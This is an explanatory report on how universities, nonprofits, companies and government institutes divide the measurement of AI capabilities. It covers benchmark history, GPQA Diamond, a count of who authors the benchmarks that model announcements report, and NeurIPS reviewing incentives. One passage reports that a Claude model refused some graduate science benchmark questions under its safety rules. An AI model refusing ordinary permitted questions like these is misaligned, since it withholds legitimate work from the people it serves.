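# How universities, nonprofits and companies divide the measurement of AI capabilities

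## What is measured and which organisations measure it

Measuring AI capabilities means giving AI models tasks and scoring what they produce, to learn what the models can do and how they compare. These are now mostly large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and, with suitable tools, carry out longer jobs on a computer. University researchers, nonprofits, the companies that build the models, commercial testing firms and government institutes all do some of the measuring.

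A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. GPQA Diamond, for example, is a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry, and a model's score is the share it gets right. An evaluation is any organised test of a model, and running a benchmark is one kind. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) includes another, in which people read two models' anonymous answers to the same open-ended request and voted for the one they preferred.

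A human baseline is the measured performance, or working time, of people on the tasks used to test a model. On GPQA, experts with PhDs reach 65%, and skilled people from outside the field reach 34% even with web access, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools and lets it act in steps. The nonprofit Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repairs to real software.

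A benchmark can mislead because of saturation, contamination or low construct validity. Saturation is the point at which the best models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. By September 2024 OpenAI judged that two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K, were saturated, and tested its new model on a school mathematics competition instead. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes a popular training dataset that turned out to contain test examples from GLUE, a language benchmark. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it claims to measure. For instance, a high mark on a law school admission test is weak evidence that a model could do a lawyer's work.

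### From punch cards to company announcements

Around 1960, several American laboratories were trying to make computers read handwriting, and each tested its methods on its own samples. Two researchers at Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky, asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards. Orr and Kang report that when the pair tested other people's methods on these characters, one method scored 19.6%, compared with 78.4% in its inventors' own test.

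Highleyman then offered copies to anyone who would pay for reproduction and postage. He called the data an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting" standard and said a proper one would need more thought, but laboratories adopted it anyway. Bledsoe, one of the recipients, developed his method on characters from 40 writers and held out those from the other ten for testing. This is probably the first recorded split between training and test data.

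The US government made the practice official in the 1980s. DARPA, the military's research funder, had spent heavily on AI in the 1960s and got few results. In 1986 its programme manager Charles Wayne introduced what became known as the common task framework, in which DARPA paid for the research, the laboratories built the systems, and a neutral agency, now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), supplied the test data and ran the tests. Some researchers hated it, and one compared it to "being in first grade again". But funders no longer had to take an engineer's word for progress, and some laboratories joined the tests without DARPA money.

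Accounts differ on how this affected the field. Orr and Kang credit the framework with winning back DARPA's trust. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) says DARPA's 1987 speech benchmark helped bring on 25 lean years, because the AI systems of the time did no better on it than simple statistical methods. Both accounts may be right if the renewed funding went to the statistical methods.

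In 2006 Netflix took over every role except that of contestant. It offered $1 million for a 10% improvement on its film recommendations, published 100 million ratings, kept a private test set and posted the rankings. A team led by AT&T researchers won in 2009 with a combination of 104 algorithms. Netflix never used the winning system because the gain in accuracy did not justify the engineering work.

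Researchers at Princeton and later Stanford built ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In 2012 an eight-layer neural network from the University of Toronto beat all rivals at classifying its images, and the result turned the field towards the methods behind today's models. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt writes in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that models kept their ImageNet ranking on other datasets, but their accuracy figures changed. This finding is relevant to every score in the sections below.

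During the ImageNet years, claims to the best result usually appeared in research papers, with methods that others could retrain on the same public data. Companies now make such claims for language models when they launch products. When Google introduced its Gemini models in 2023, it reported results on more than 50 benchmarks and claimed the best result to date on 30 of them. Anthropic included a table comparing benchmark scores with competitors' in its launch announcement for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and Hardt notes that chief executives now recite their scores to shareholders. He also points out that companies now train their models on huge collections of web text, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a test was in the training data, and a worse model may score higher because it was trained on more of the test.

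### GPQA Diamond, from authors to archive

A published score involves five jobs: writing a test, running it, checking the result, collecting results over time, and choosing which results to publicise. GPQA Diamond has been through all five in under three years.

David Rein and seven co-authors, mainly at New York University, released GPQA in November 2023. They hired specialists to write questions that other specialists in the same field could answer and that outsiders could not, even with a search engine. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from a commercial testing firm, explains that the Diamond subset keeps only the questions that the expert checkers answered correctly and that at most one of three non-experts got right. This selection makes the questions clearer, but it means the original experts' scores are not a fair baseline for the subset, because their correct answers helped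 determine which questions were kept. OpenAI recruited a new group of PhDs for its own comparison. Published baselines still vary, and Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the documentation for a widely shared piece of test code, gives 65% at the top and 69.7% below its results.

The questions and answers in GPQA Diamond never change, but hardly anyone still runs the test with its original code. Epoch AI compared four popular software packages for running it and found differences in the wording of the instructions and in the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. With variations of this kind, one open model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%, which is within the noise for 198 questions.

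Other testing choices affect scores more. Inspect Evals lists GPT-5.1 at 65.2%, while Vals AI lists it at 86.6%. The most likely cause is how long the model reasoned before answering, which testers can set. Strict scoring can also lower a score. Epoch AI recorded 15% for one weak model, below the 25% expected from blind guessing, because the model kept putting its answers in the wrong format. Testers of Claude Fable 5 also had to decide how to handle science questions that its safety rules made it refuse. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Vals AI got 93.18% when an older Claude model answered the refused questions, and a far lower score when refusals counted as wrong.

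Checking means that someone other than the model builder repeats the test. Epoch AI (2024) launched its Benchmarking Hub partly so that people would not have to rely on self-reported scores, which are results that builders publish about their own models. GPQA Diamond was one of the Hub's first two benchmarks. Epoch AI later compared published GPQA Diamond scores with its own reruns for eight leading models, one per company, and found no statistically significant difference for any of them.

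This suggests that the published scores were not grossly inflated, but it doesn't rule out small advantages. With Epoch's margins of error, only a gap of roughly four to six percentage points would have counted as significant, and six of the eight published scores were slightly above the rerun. The eight also exclude the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which Anthropic reported 65%, while Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs, give or take three points. Epoch attributes the gap to differences in settings, but could not say which, because testers often do not publish their instructions and temperature.

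Even an independent rerun of an evaluation can share code with the original. Epoch built its GPQA Diamond code on Inspect Evals, whose version is based on code from OpenAI.

A trend series, a run of comparable measurements over time, is most useful when one tester keeps the same procedure for years. Vals AI's GPQA Diamond page shows OpenAI models rising from 30.6% for GPT-3.5 to 73.2% for o1, 85.6% for GPT-5 and 95.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A series lasts only as long as the benchmark distinguishes between models, which GPQA Diamond no longer does. On the same page, first and tenth place are 2.3 percentage points apart, or four to five of the 198 questions. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called GPQA "clearly saturated" in May, and Vals AI has since archived the benchmark and stopped running it on new models. Longer records need a measure that outlasts a single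 test, such as a capability index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale, or a time horizon, the length of task a model can complete.

Model builders have mostly done the last job, choosing what to publicise. In March 2024, Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* put GPQA first in its list of record results. Claude 3 Opus scored 50.4%, averaged over ten runs, and the GPT-4 score beside it, 35.7%, came from GPQA's creators. Other rows of the results table compare scores obtained by different methods. For GSM8K, the table compares Opus's score without worked examples to a Google-reported score for a Google model that used a majority vote over 32 attempts. The table labels each method, but a reader in a hurry may notice only which number is higher.

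Six months later, OpenAI opened its o1 announcement by claiming that the model "exceeds human PhD-level accuracy" on GPQA. Further down, OpenAI warned that this does not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects, and an appendix gave the scores by subject (92.8% in physics, 64.7% in chemistry). The opening claim was accurate, but it spread much more widely than the scores in the appendix. By June 2026, Anthropic had reported a score of 94.1% for its Mythos 5 model, called the benchmark saturated and planned to stop reporting it, according to Buntz (2026) in *How Claude Fable 5 stacks up against Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5*.

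### The five kinds of organisation

Universities have written many of the best-known benchmarks. Researchers at Princeton led the work on SWE-bench, which SWE-bench Verified is based on. Stanford also runs tests in its HELM project, which evaluates many language models on the same benchmarks under the same conditions.

Independent research organisations, most of them nonprofits, study AI models but are neither universities nor model developers. METR, in California, is known for measuring time horizons. Epoch AI reruns other people's benchmarks, collects outside results and has written its own benchmark, FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Philanthropic grants and donations fund most of Epoch AI's benchmarking, and some of the work is commissioned.

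Model builders are the companies and institutes that train and release models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They test their own models and publish the scores, and they also write benchmarks that others use. OpenAI's HealthBench, for example, tests models on 5,000 health conversations.

Commercial evaluators test models made by others and earn money from testing or related services. Artificial Analysis, among the most visible, runs GPQA Diamond itself, and GPT-6 Astra has the top score of 96.3%. It publishes each model's cost and speed next to its accuracy, which is useful to customers choosing between models. It also writes private benchmarks and runs its own versions of tests from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and IBM.

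Among government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute's role is closest to the one NIST played in the 1980s, although it concentrates on risks and tests some models before their release. It also wrote Inspect, the free testing software that Epoch AI uses to run its evaluations.

These categories describe employers, and people and projects sometimes cross them. The handwriting data that started the tradition came from a telephone company's laboratory. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI paid software developers to screen the Princeton group's problems, then worked with the original authors to release the 500 that passed. The Allen Institute for AI is a nonprofit, but this report counts it as a model builder because it also trains and releases models.

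Individual researchers are even harder to classify, because many hold two posts or move between them. GPQA is regarded as a university benchmark, but Rein listed both New York University and the company Cohere on the paper, and later worked at METR. The senior author, Samuel Bowman, listed both Anthropic and his university, so Anthropic's announcement of March 2024 featured a test that one of its own researchers had helped to write. The questions are public and many others have run them, so it is hard to see what advantage this gave the company. These overlapping affiliations do complicate any count of who writes benchmarks. GPQA belongs to a university if papers are classified by the first address listed, but it also belongs to industry if having any author at a model builder is enough.

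## Who writes the benchmarks that AI companies report

The most detailed count of who writes the benchmarks that AI companies report is in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026). It covers 231 benchmarks found in the announcements of 139 model releases from 2025 by 11 model builders. Companies employed 43.9% of the benchmarks' authors, and universities employed 39.0%.

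The 44% figure is a share of the people who wrote the tests. It doesn't show that companies wrote 44% of the tests, because one test can have five authors while another has hundreds.

### Collecting the announcements and coding the authors

Seven of the builders are Western (the Allen Institute for AI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai). Baack and colleagues chose them for their results in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on anonymous answers from two models, and for their inclusion in Stanford University's list of notable models. Of the 139 releases, 104 are open models, which anyone can download, and 35 are closed. The researchers included a benchmark in the dataset if the announcement named it and gave a score for it in a main table or figure. They found no such benchmark in 27 releases.

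The dataset's documentation, *benchmarking cultures 25* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026), describes how the researchers classified benchmark authors. A script fetched the author list of each benchmark's paper from a preprint server, and the researchers added other papers by hand. Where a paper separated its core authors from wider staff or advisers, they kept only the core authors. They used the affiliations printed on the paper, so GPQA's David Rein should count for New York University and Cohere, not his later employer, METR. They then sorted the institutions into academia, industry, nonprofit, government and independent, unless the paper left the affiliation unclear.

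Dual affiliations like Rein's have little effect on the totals. Only 198 authors, or 8.1%, had more than one affiliation, which implies a total of about 2,440 authors. The most common pairing was a university and a nonprofit, mainly because staff at the Allen Institute for AI often also hold university posts. About 43 people, less than 2% of authors, had both a university and a company affiliation.

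The table gives the results as percentages of authors. The "2025" rows cover only benchmarks that came out that year.

| Authors | Industry | Academia | Nonprofit | Government | Independent | Other or unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.9 | 39.0 | 10.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 5.7 |
| All, 2025 | 49.3 | 33.0 | 6.8 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 9.6 |
| Western | 52.3 | 38.2 | 9.1 | 0.4 | – | – |
| Western, 2025 | 64.5 | 27.9 | 7.4 | 0.2 | – | – |
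| Chinese | 42.6 | 42.8 | 14.7 | – | – | – |
| Chinese, 2025 | 46.2 | 45.4 | 8.3 | – | – | – |

According to the documentation, the regional figures divide benchmark authors by region, regardless of who used their tests. If Alibaba highlights a test by Google researchers in California, those researchers count as Western. The 64.5% therefore describes Western authors of new benchmarks, not what Western companies chose to report. In their text, however, Baack and colleagues present the regional figures as a comparison of Western and Chinese model builders.

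The industry category includes every private company, from OpenAI and Google to Scale AI, which sells training data and testing services. The nonprofit category includes the Allen Institute, which builds models, so independent research organisations account for less than the category's 10.1%. The whole dataset has about ten government authors.

Baack and colleagues conclude that companies increasingly write the benchmarks used in model announcements. The higher industry share among benchmarks from 2025 fits that conclusion, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the dataset includes only benchmarks that were in use that year. Older tests are included because builders kept using them, while a new test may be included only because the company that wrote it has just launched it alongside a model. Companies could therefore account for a larger share of new tests than of old ones in any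 year, even if their share were not growing over time. The researchers acknowledge that one year of announcements cannot reveal longer trends. Repeating the count for 2026 would help show whether the industry share is rising.

### In-house tests and shared tests

Model builders helped write 36 of the benchmarks that they then used on their own models. OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own. More than half of the 36 date from 2025, compared with 28.1% of all the benchmarks. Sometimes a company releases a benchmark and a model together. The dataset lists the launch announcement for GPT-4.1 as the source for GraphWalks, an OpenAI benchmark.

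A company that writes its own test can choose tasks that suit its model, but it may also have a good reason to write one if no outside test covers the ability it has been working on. Counting how many benchmarks were written by companies doesn't show which motive a company had.

In-house tests make up only 16% of the benchmarks. The industry share of authors is much higher because it also includes researchers at companies that don't build models, researchers at model builders whose tests a competitor used, and company researchers who joined university projects.

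Most benchmarks (146, or 63.2%) were highlighted by only one builder, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in just one model release. At most 36 of the 146 were in-house tests, so at least 110 came from someone else, and builders differ mainly in which outside tests they pick. A reader who compares two launches will find few scores on the same benchmarks.

Among Western builders, 70.3% of tests have a single user, compared with 64.7% among Chinese builders. Both figures are higher than the overall share because a test with one Western and one Chinese user counts as single-user in each region but not overall.

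A small group of tests did become common property. To rank them, Baack and colleagues multiplied the number of builders that highlighted a test by the number of releases, then took the square root. This keeps a company with many releases from pushing its favourite test to the top by itself. The ten most popular were:

1. AIME 2025, from a mathematics competition for American school students
2. GPQA Diamond
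3. LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems
4. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU
5. AIME 2024
6. MMMU, college-level questions that include images
7. SWE-bench Verified
8. SimpleQA, short factual questions
9. Humanity's Last Exam, very hard questions from dozens of subjects
10. MMLU, multiple-choice questions on a wide range of subjects

University groups led work on five of these (GPQA, LiveCodeBench, MMLU-Pro, MMMU and MMLU), and the AIME problems come from a competition much older than language models. OpenAI wrote SimpleQA and helped write SWE-bench Verified. Universities' 39% share of authors therefore understates their role in the shared tests, because each author counts equally, whether they worked on GPQA or on a test that appeared in one announcement.

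Many announcements left out even the shared tests. AIME 2025 appeared in 46.8% of them, and HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition and the 15th most popular test, appeared in 16.0%. The choice of tests also differed by region and type of model. GPQA Diamond ranked first among Western builders and eighth among Chinese ones, while LiveCodeBench ranked first for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and 14th for closed models.

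### What the announcements emphasise

Baack and colleagues classify ten of the fifteen most popular tests as mathematics. They report a figure of 41.7% for mathematics, but that is its share of category labels, and a test can have several labels. One of the ten tests is GPQA Diamond, which their breakdown shows covers chemistry, physics and biology, so the better count is probably nine.

The researchers also looked at five popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning: GPQA Diamond, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, MMMU and Humanity's Last Exam. Across the five, 30.4% of the questions are on science, 7.3% on law and 3.1% on art and design. About a third of the science questions are mathematics. These percentages pool about 42,000 questions, so larger tests count for more, and GPQA Diamond's 198 questions barely affect the percentages. GPQA Diamond is entirely science, and 41% of Humanity's Last Exam is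 mathematics.

The emphasis of new benchmarks changed in 2025. All 12 benchmarks that the researchers classed as strategic planning came out that year. These require a model to plan and carry out the steps towards a goal. The number of new mathematics benchmarks fell from 14 in 2024 to eight in 2025.

Model builders often gave the same test different labels. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning. xAI called it a coding test in one release and later put it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Alibaba's labels included "post-training" and "text", which look more like table headings than views about what the test measures. Still, a reader who looks only at the headings could take one coding score as evidence of several abilities.

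GPQA's creators wanted hard questions for experiments on how people can supervise AI systems whose answers they cannot easily check. Companies instead used the scores as a measure of scientific knowledge. University authors may decide what is in a test, but they have little control over how a company presents the score.

Outside criticism did not seem to deter companies from reporting a benchmark. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that many of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam were doubtful, but more than 60% of the mentions of the test in the companies' announcements came after that report. Companies may have had commercial reasons to keep reporting a test that their competitors were also reporting, though the study did not ask them.

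### Counting people and counting tests

Academics' share of authors can be very different from their share of tests. Suppose companies write nine tests with ten authors each, and a university group writes one test with 200 authors. Academics are then 200 of the 290 authors, or 69%, but they wrote only 10% of the tests.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the company Scale AI gathered the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam from specialists around the world. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) lists an organising team of 22 people, nine of whom worked on it at the Center and 13 at Scale AI, followed by roughly a thousand others, most of whom contributed questions. The version in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), names only the two organisations and a consortium of contributors in its byline.

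Under the rule in the dataset's documentation, only the organising team of Humanity's Last Exam should count, because the paper separates it from the contributors. The paper would then add 13 industry authors, nine nonprofit authors and no academics, although academics wrote many of the questions. Baack and colleagues seem to have applied the rule, because the academic share for 2025 is lower than the share for all years. Counting a thousand extra names, most of them probably from universities, would have pushed it well above.

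This decision about a single test can reverse the study's main result, because adding a thousand academics to the roughly 2,440 authors in the dataset puts academia ahead of industry by 57% to 31%. The rule seems right for learning who designs and controls a test, but not for learning whose expertise went into it.

Tests without a paper cause the opposite problem, because they have no author list to count. The dataset lists no paper for AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 or Aider Polyglot (a coding test), which are four of the 15 most popular benchmarks. One of these four is the most popular test in the dataset, yet it has no visible influence on the percentages. Ten of the dataset's first 100 entries in alphabetical order have no paper.

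The number of benchmarks also depends somewhat on what counts as a separate test. GPQA has three entries, for different selections of its questions, and HealthBench has two.

A simple remedy is to give each test equal weight and divide that weight among its authors' employers. The dataset makes this possible because it lists the mix of affiliations for every benchmark, but the published percentages pool all the authors, which hides how companies and universities work together. An industry share of 44% could mean that companies alone wrote 44% of the tests, or that nearly every test had some company authors.

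*Measuring what Matters* (2025), another review, covers language-model benchmarks in the research literature and suggests that collaboration is common. It classifies 230 papers as academic, 33 as industry and 186 as mixed, with authors from both. Four others fall outside these groups. Companies wrote 7% of the papers alone but took part in 48%. These papers are a different sample, and many of their tests may never have appeared in a launch announcement. But the large mixed group is a good reason to doubt that companies and universities simply compete to write tests.

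### Announcements, system cards and internal testing

Launch announcements are the most public record of a company's tests, but many companies also publish a fuller technical document, called a system card or model card, about a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Baack and colleagues left these documents out because they wanted to study how companies advertise models to the general public.

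The researchers judged that none of the 231 benchmarks addressed bias, harm or safety. For example, they found no test of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material that a model reads. HealthBench comes closest to an exception, because the researchers' definition of its category includes the safety of health answers. They also point out that companies usually put safety results in model cards. The finding is therefore good evidence that companies did not use safety scores to promote their models in 2025, but it is not evidence that they skipped safety tests.

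Model cards also include few of the benchmarks found in academic conference papers. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) covers 166 benchmarks from AI companies' model cards, 106 from industry indices and 321 from papers at leading conferences. Only 13 of the conference benchmarks also appeared in either of the other groups. So a benchmark that a university group publishes at a leading conference is unlikely to appear in a company's results, even though university groups wrote many of the tests that companies use most.

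Companies also run tests that they never publish. Baack and colleagues think it unlikely that a company's announcements reflect all of its internal evaluations. Companies probably write most of these internal tests themselves. If so, they write a larger share of all the tests in use than counts of published work show.

### Companies build nearly all the models

Companies and universities both write benchmarks, but companies have largely taken over building the leading models. The two sectors did roughly equal amounts of AI research until the early 2000s. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson described the shift since then in the journal *Science* in 2023, and Eastwood summarised their findings for MIT in *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*. About 70% of people with AI PhDs were taking jobs in private industry, up from 20% two decades earlier. Companies' hiring of AI researchers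 had grown eightfold since 2006, while the number of research faculty stayed about level. Companies built the year's largest models 96% of the time.

Eastwood also credits industry with 91% of "leading benchmarks", which seems to contradict the count by Baack and colleagues. But he loosely describes benchmarks as "models used to measure progress", so the figure most likely refers to how often a company's model held the top score, not to who wrote the test.

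Ahmed worried that benchmarks set by industry would steer academic research towards industry's interests. The 2025 announcements partly support this worry, since about half of the newest tests' authors worked for companies. But the tests that builders shared most widely still came largely from universities.

Companies produced 60% of notable AI models in 2023 and nearly 90% in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the share above 90%.

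Epoch AI's database sorts more than 3,700 models, from the 1950s to the present, by their authors' employers. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* explains that a model counts as a collaboration between industry and academia if at least 30% of its authors come from each. Each model counts once, however many authors it has, and the same rule would work for benchmarks.

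Under the criteria in Epoch AI's *AI models*, a model can qualify as "notable" by improving on the best result on a recognised benchmark, so the people who write benchmarks have some influence on which models enter the count. Our World in Data lists another criterion: a model can also qualify by costing more than a million dollars to train, which favours companies.

These details could change companies' share of notable models by some percentage points, but they are unlikely to close the gap between that 90% share and companies' 44% share of benchmark authors. The main reason for the gap is probably cost. Thompson told Eastwood that academics risked being priced out of AI research, and most universities can't afford the computing power needed for a leading model, whereas a good set of test questions mainly takes specialists' time.

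## How academic publishing shapes what gets measured

Academics can write tests for models that their universities can't afford to train. But they need publications to get jobs and grants, so the kinds of paper that conferences accept influence which tests they write. The fullest records come from NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, which has had a separate track for datasets and benchmarks since 2021.

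Conference records show what authors submitted and reviewers accepted, but not which tests researchers never wrote because they expected rejection. Evidence about motives comes from interviews and published criticism and is weaker.

### The NeurIPS track in numbers

Before 2021, NeurIPS accepted fewer than five papers a year that proposed new datasets, and about ten that compared algorithms across many datasets. Vanschoren and Yeung, in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track*, partly blamed reviewing rules that suited papers about algorithms. For example, reviewers were not supposed to know who wrote a paper, but datasets are often hosted on websites that identify their creators. The new track let reviewers see authors' names and required authors to explain how they had collected their data and would maintain it.

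| Year | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 484 | 174 | 36.0% | 548 |
| 2022 | 447 | 163 | 36.5% | 1,064 |
| 2023 | 987 | 322 | 32.6% | – |
| 2024 | 1,820 | 460 | 25.3% | 1,844 |
| 2025 | 1,995 | – | – | 2,680 |

The 2021 figures come from *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers* (Vanschoren and Yeung, 2021). For 2022, the table uses the count NeurIPS published at the time (NeurIPS, 2022), although a NeurIPS fact sheet from a year later lists 487 submissions for 2022. By either count, submissions stayed about level from 2021 to 2022 and then roughly doubled twice.

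The jump from about 15 papers a year to 174 is the clearest sign in these records that a venue affects how many of these papers researchers write, though some would probably have gone to other conferences anyway. The totals overstate the number of new tests, because people can also use datasets to train models. In 2021, 55% of the accepted papers introduced only datasets, 20% introduced only benchmarks and 25% introduced both.

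The NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track has become harder to get into. By 2024 its acceptance rate was almost the same as the main track's 25.8%, according to NeurIPS. The chairs wanted this, and *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) describes their two years of work to bring the track up to the main conference's standards. It gives no acceptance figure for 2025, but a NeurIPS fact sheet lists 5,290 acceptances from 21,575 submissions that year without separating the tracks. At that rate, the datasets track would have accepted about 490 papers.

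The chairs also found datasets harder to judge than algorithms. A dataset is seldom "technically incorrect", so reviewers' scores ran high and close together. Its value is also partly a matter of opinion, because a dataset for a small, neglected field may be worth as much as one for a popular problem. In 2025 the chairs therefore asked senior reviewers to rank the papers they oversaw and to explain the merits of any that scored below the track's average of 4.25. This gave a paper on a less popular problem a second chance if a senior reviewer argued for it.

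### What the rules reward

In 2024, NeurIPS only encouraged authors to describe their data in Croissant, a machine-readable format. A year later, it made Croissant files compulsory and recommended four hosting sites: Dataverse, Kaggle, Hugging Face and OpenML. Its 2025 call for papers also required authors to submit their datasets and benchmark code. In *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks*, the track's organisers, Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues, said they wanted important datasets to get both recognition and scrutiny.

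These rules reward data that a stranger can find, load and legally reuse, and they discourage authors from sharing data only on request. However, a dataset can meet all of them and still contain many wrong answers.

NeurIPS reported that most accepted papers included the compulsory Croissant information, although 11.9% of first submissions lacked a licence and 4.9% lacked a description. Few authors filled in an optional part of the same format, which covers how people collected the data, its biases and any sensitive content. The same people were filling in the same kind of file, so this difference is a small piece of direct evidence that publication rules change what researchers do.

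NeurIPS surveyed authors and reviewers after announcing its 2025 decisions, and 851 authors and 155 reviewers replied. Among the authors, 82% found the hosting process smooth, 63% thought the new hosting and metadata rules raised standards, and 58% agreed that the new requirements made reviews fairer or more thorough. Another 25% said review quality needed to improve. Some complained about AI-generated feedback, and others about reviewers who cared more about new methods than real-world impact.

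Most of the reviewers surveyed (77%) found the datasets easy to access, but 11% had judged the paper without looking at the data. The 155 respondents were fewer than 6% of the track's reviewers. If more conscientious reviewers were more likely to reply, the true share who never opened the data is higher than 11%. The survey measured opinions, and nobody compared error counts in datasets from before and after the rules.

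For 2026, NeurIPS renamed the track Evaluations and Datasets and declared evaluation "a scientific object of study". Authors can now submit a paper whose only contribution is reproducing an earlier evaluation, showing why a benchmark fails, or reporting a negative result. NeurIPS had welcomed audits of existing datasets since 2021, so the change is partly one of emphasis. The new rules are stricter about data, requiring authors to say what claims about AI systems their dataset can support. NeurIPS tells reviewers that "Datasets-as-endpoints don't meet the bar on their own".

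Under the same guidelines, a benchmark paper need not beat an earlier result, and reviewers consider whether another team could rerun the test from the paper. Reviewers no longer see authors' names by default, which should help authors from little-known institutions. The rules on code are less consistent. The NeurIPS call for papers requires code for a benchmark suite, while the guidelines for judging benchmark papers only "strongly encourage" it and allow authors to leave it out if they justify doing so. The NeurIPS hosting rules now also require a minimum amount of information on bias and data collection, which authors skipped when it was optional.

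NeurIPS was due to announce its first decisions under these rules on 24 September 2026. The share of accepted papers that audit or reproduce earlier work will be a good test of whether the new name has had any effect.

### Hurried reviewing

The track had 2.4 reviewers per submission in 2022, 1.0 in 2024 and 1.3 in 2025. If each paper gets four reviews, the average reviewer's load rose from fewer than two papers to about four, then fell to about three.

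*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how heavier loads could affect research itself. In the model, authors either aim for acceptance or explore riskier questions, and reviewers either check carefully or go by quick signs of merit. An author gains α + β*y* more from aiming for acceptance than from exploring, where *y* is the share of quick reviews. A reviewer gains γ + κ*x* more from working quickly than from checking carefully, where *x* is the share of authors who aim for acceptance. The reviewer's gain rises with *x* because more routine papers make careful checking more of a burden.

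Suppose that α and γ are negative, so that nobody gains by cutting corners while everyone else is careful, but that β and κ are large enough to make α + β and γ + κ positive. A careful community and a hurried one are then both stable. Authors gain by aiming for acceptance once the share of quick reviews passes −α/β, and reviewers gain by reviewing quickly once the share of acceptance-seeking authors passes −γ/κ. In a hurried community, an author or reviewer who becomes careful alone is worse off.

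For benchmarks, the safe choice might be another dataset in a familiar format, and the risky one an audit of a test that everybody uses. But Liu and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration and call the result a warning, not a forecast. They also study AI research in general, focusing on papers and reviews that AI systems write. The reviewer counts and the 11% who skipped the data are consistent with the model but are far too little evidence to show that NeurIPS is near a tipping point.

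### New tests and familiar ones

Critics often say that academics get credit for a new dataset but little for maintaining one or repeating someone else's results. NeurIPS found that 84% of the papers accepted in 2025 introduced new datasets. Without the same figure for rejected papers, readers can't tell whether reviewers preferred new datasets or authors rarely submitted anything else.

Conferences can't easily reward authors for maintaining their data, because reviewers judge a paper before that work happens. Since 2021 authors have had to accept responsibility for keeping their data available, but reviewers can only take into account their promise to do so.

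Testing AI agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps, takes considerable work. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that setting up one such benchmark could take a person a week and running it could take several more. As a result, leaderboards often lacked the newest models. Old code also stops working. Several agent scaffolds broke when OpenAI removed one setting from the interface to two of its models.

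Researchers who test a new method have the opposite incentive from those who write tests, because they benefit from using a test that reviewers already know. When Vanschoren and Yeung founded the track, they wrote that record results on a few popular datasets helped get papers accepted, while results on lesser-known, more realistic data were harder to publish.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 studies critical of AI benchmarks from 2014 to 2024. It cites Ott and colleagues, who analyzed 3,765 benchmarks and found that only a small minority came into wide use. It also cites Koch and colleagues, who found that research communities were concentrating on fewer and fewer datasets, and that a handful of elite institutions had introduced the dominant ones.

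Together, these two incentives would produce many new tests and very few that anyone uses. Consistent with this, *Harder Than the Task* finds that few conference benchmarks reach companies' model cards. The pattern is well measured, but the motives behind it are mostly inferred. Tests can also go unused because they are poor or nobody needed them.

For their review, Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre started from well-cited critiques, followed their citations, and kept only papers mainly about the weaknesses of benchmarks. The review is therefore a good guide to which complaints recur, but it can't show how common the problems are.

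### Automatic scoring and public answers

A multiple-choice test costs almost nothing to mark, while paying a panel of doctors to read a model's advice is expensive. This probably pushes academics towards questions with answers a computer can check. In their review, Eriksson and colleagues report complaints that benchmarks rely too heavily on multiple choice, and that the demand for a single clear number has narrowed AI research. Nobody in the review measured how much the cost of marking affects what academics choose to test.

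The closest evidence comes from medicine. Blagec and colleagues compared existing clinical benchmarks with the tasks that clinicians wanted AI to do. Most of the benchmarks did not meet the clinicians' needs, and the most urgently requested tasks had no benchmark. This gap could come from the cost of marking, privacy rules on patient data, or computer scientists not consulting doctors.

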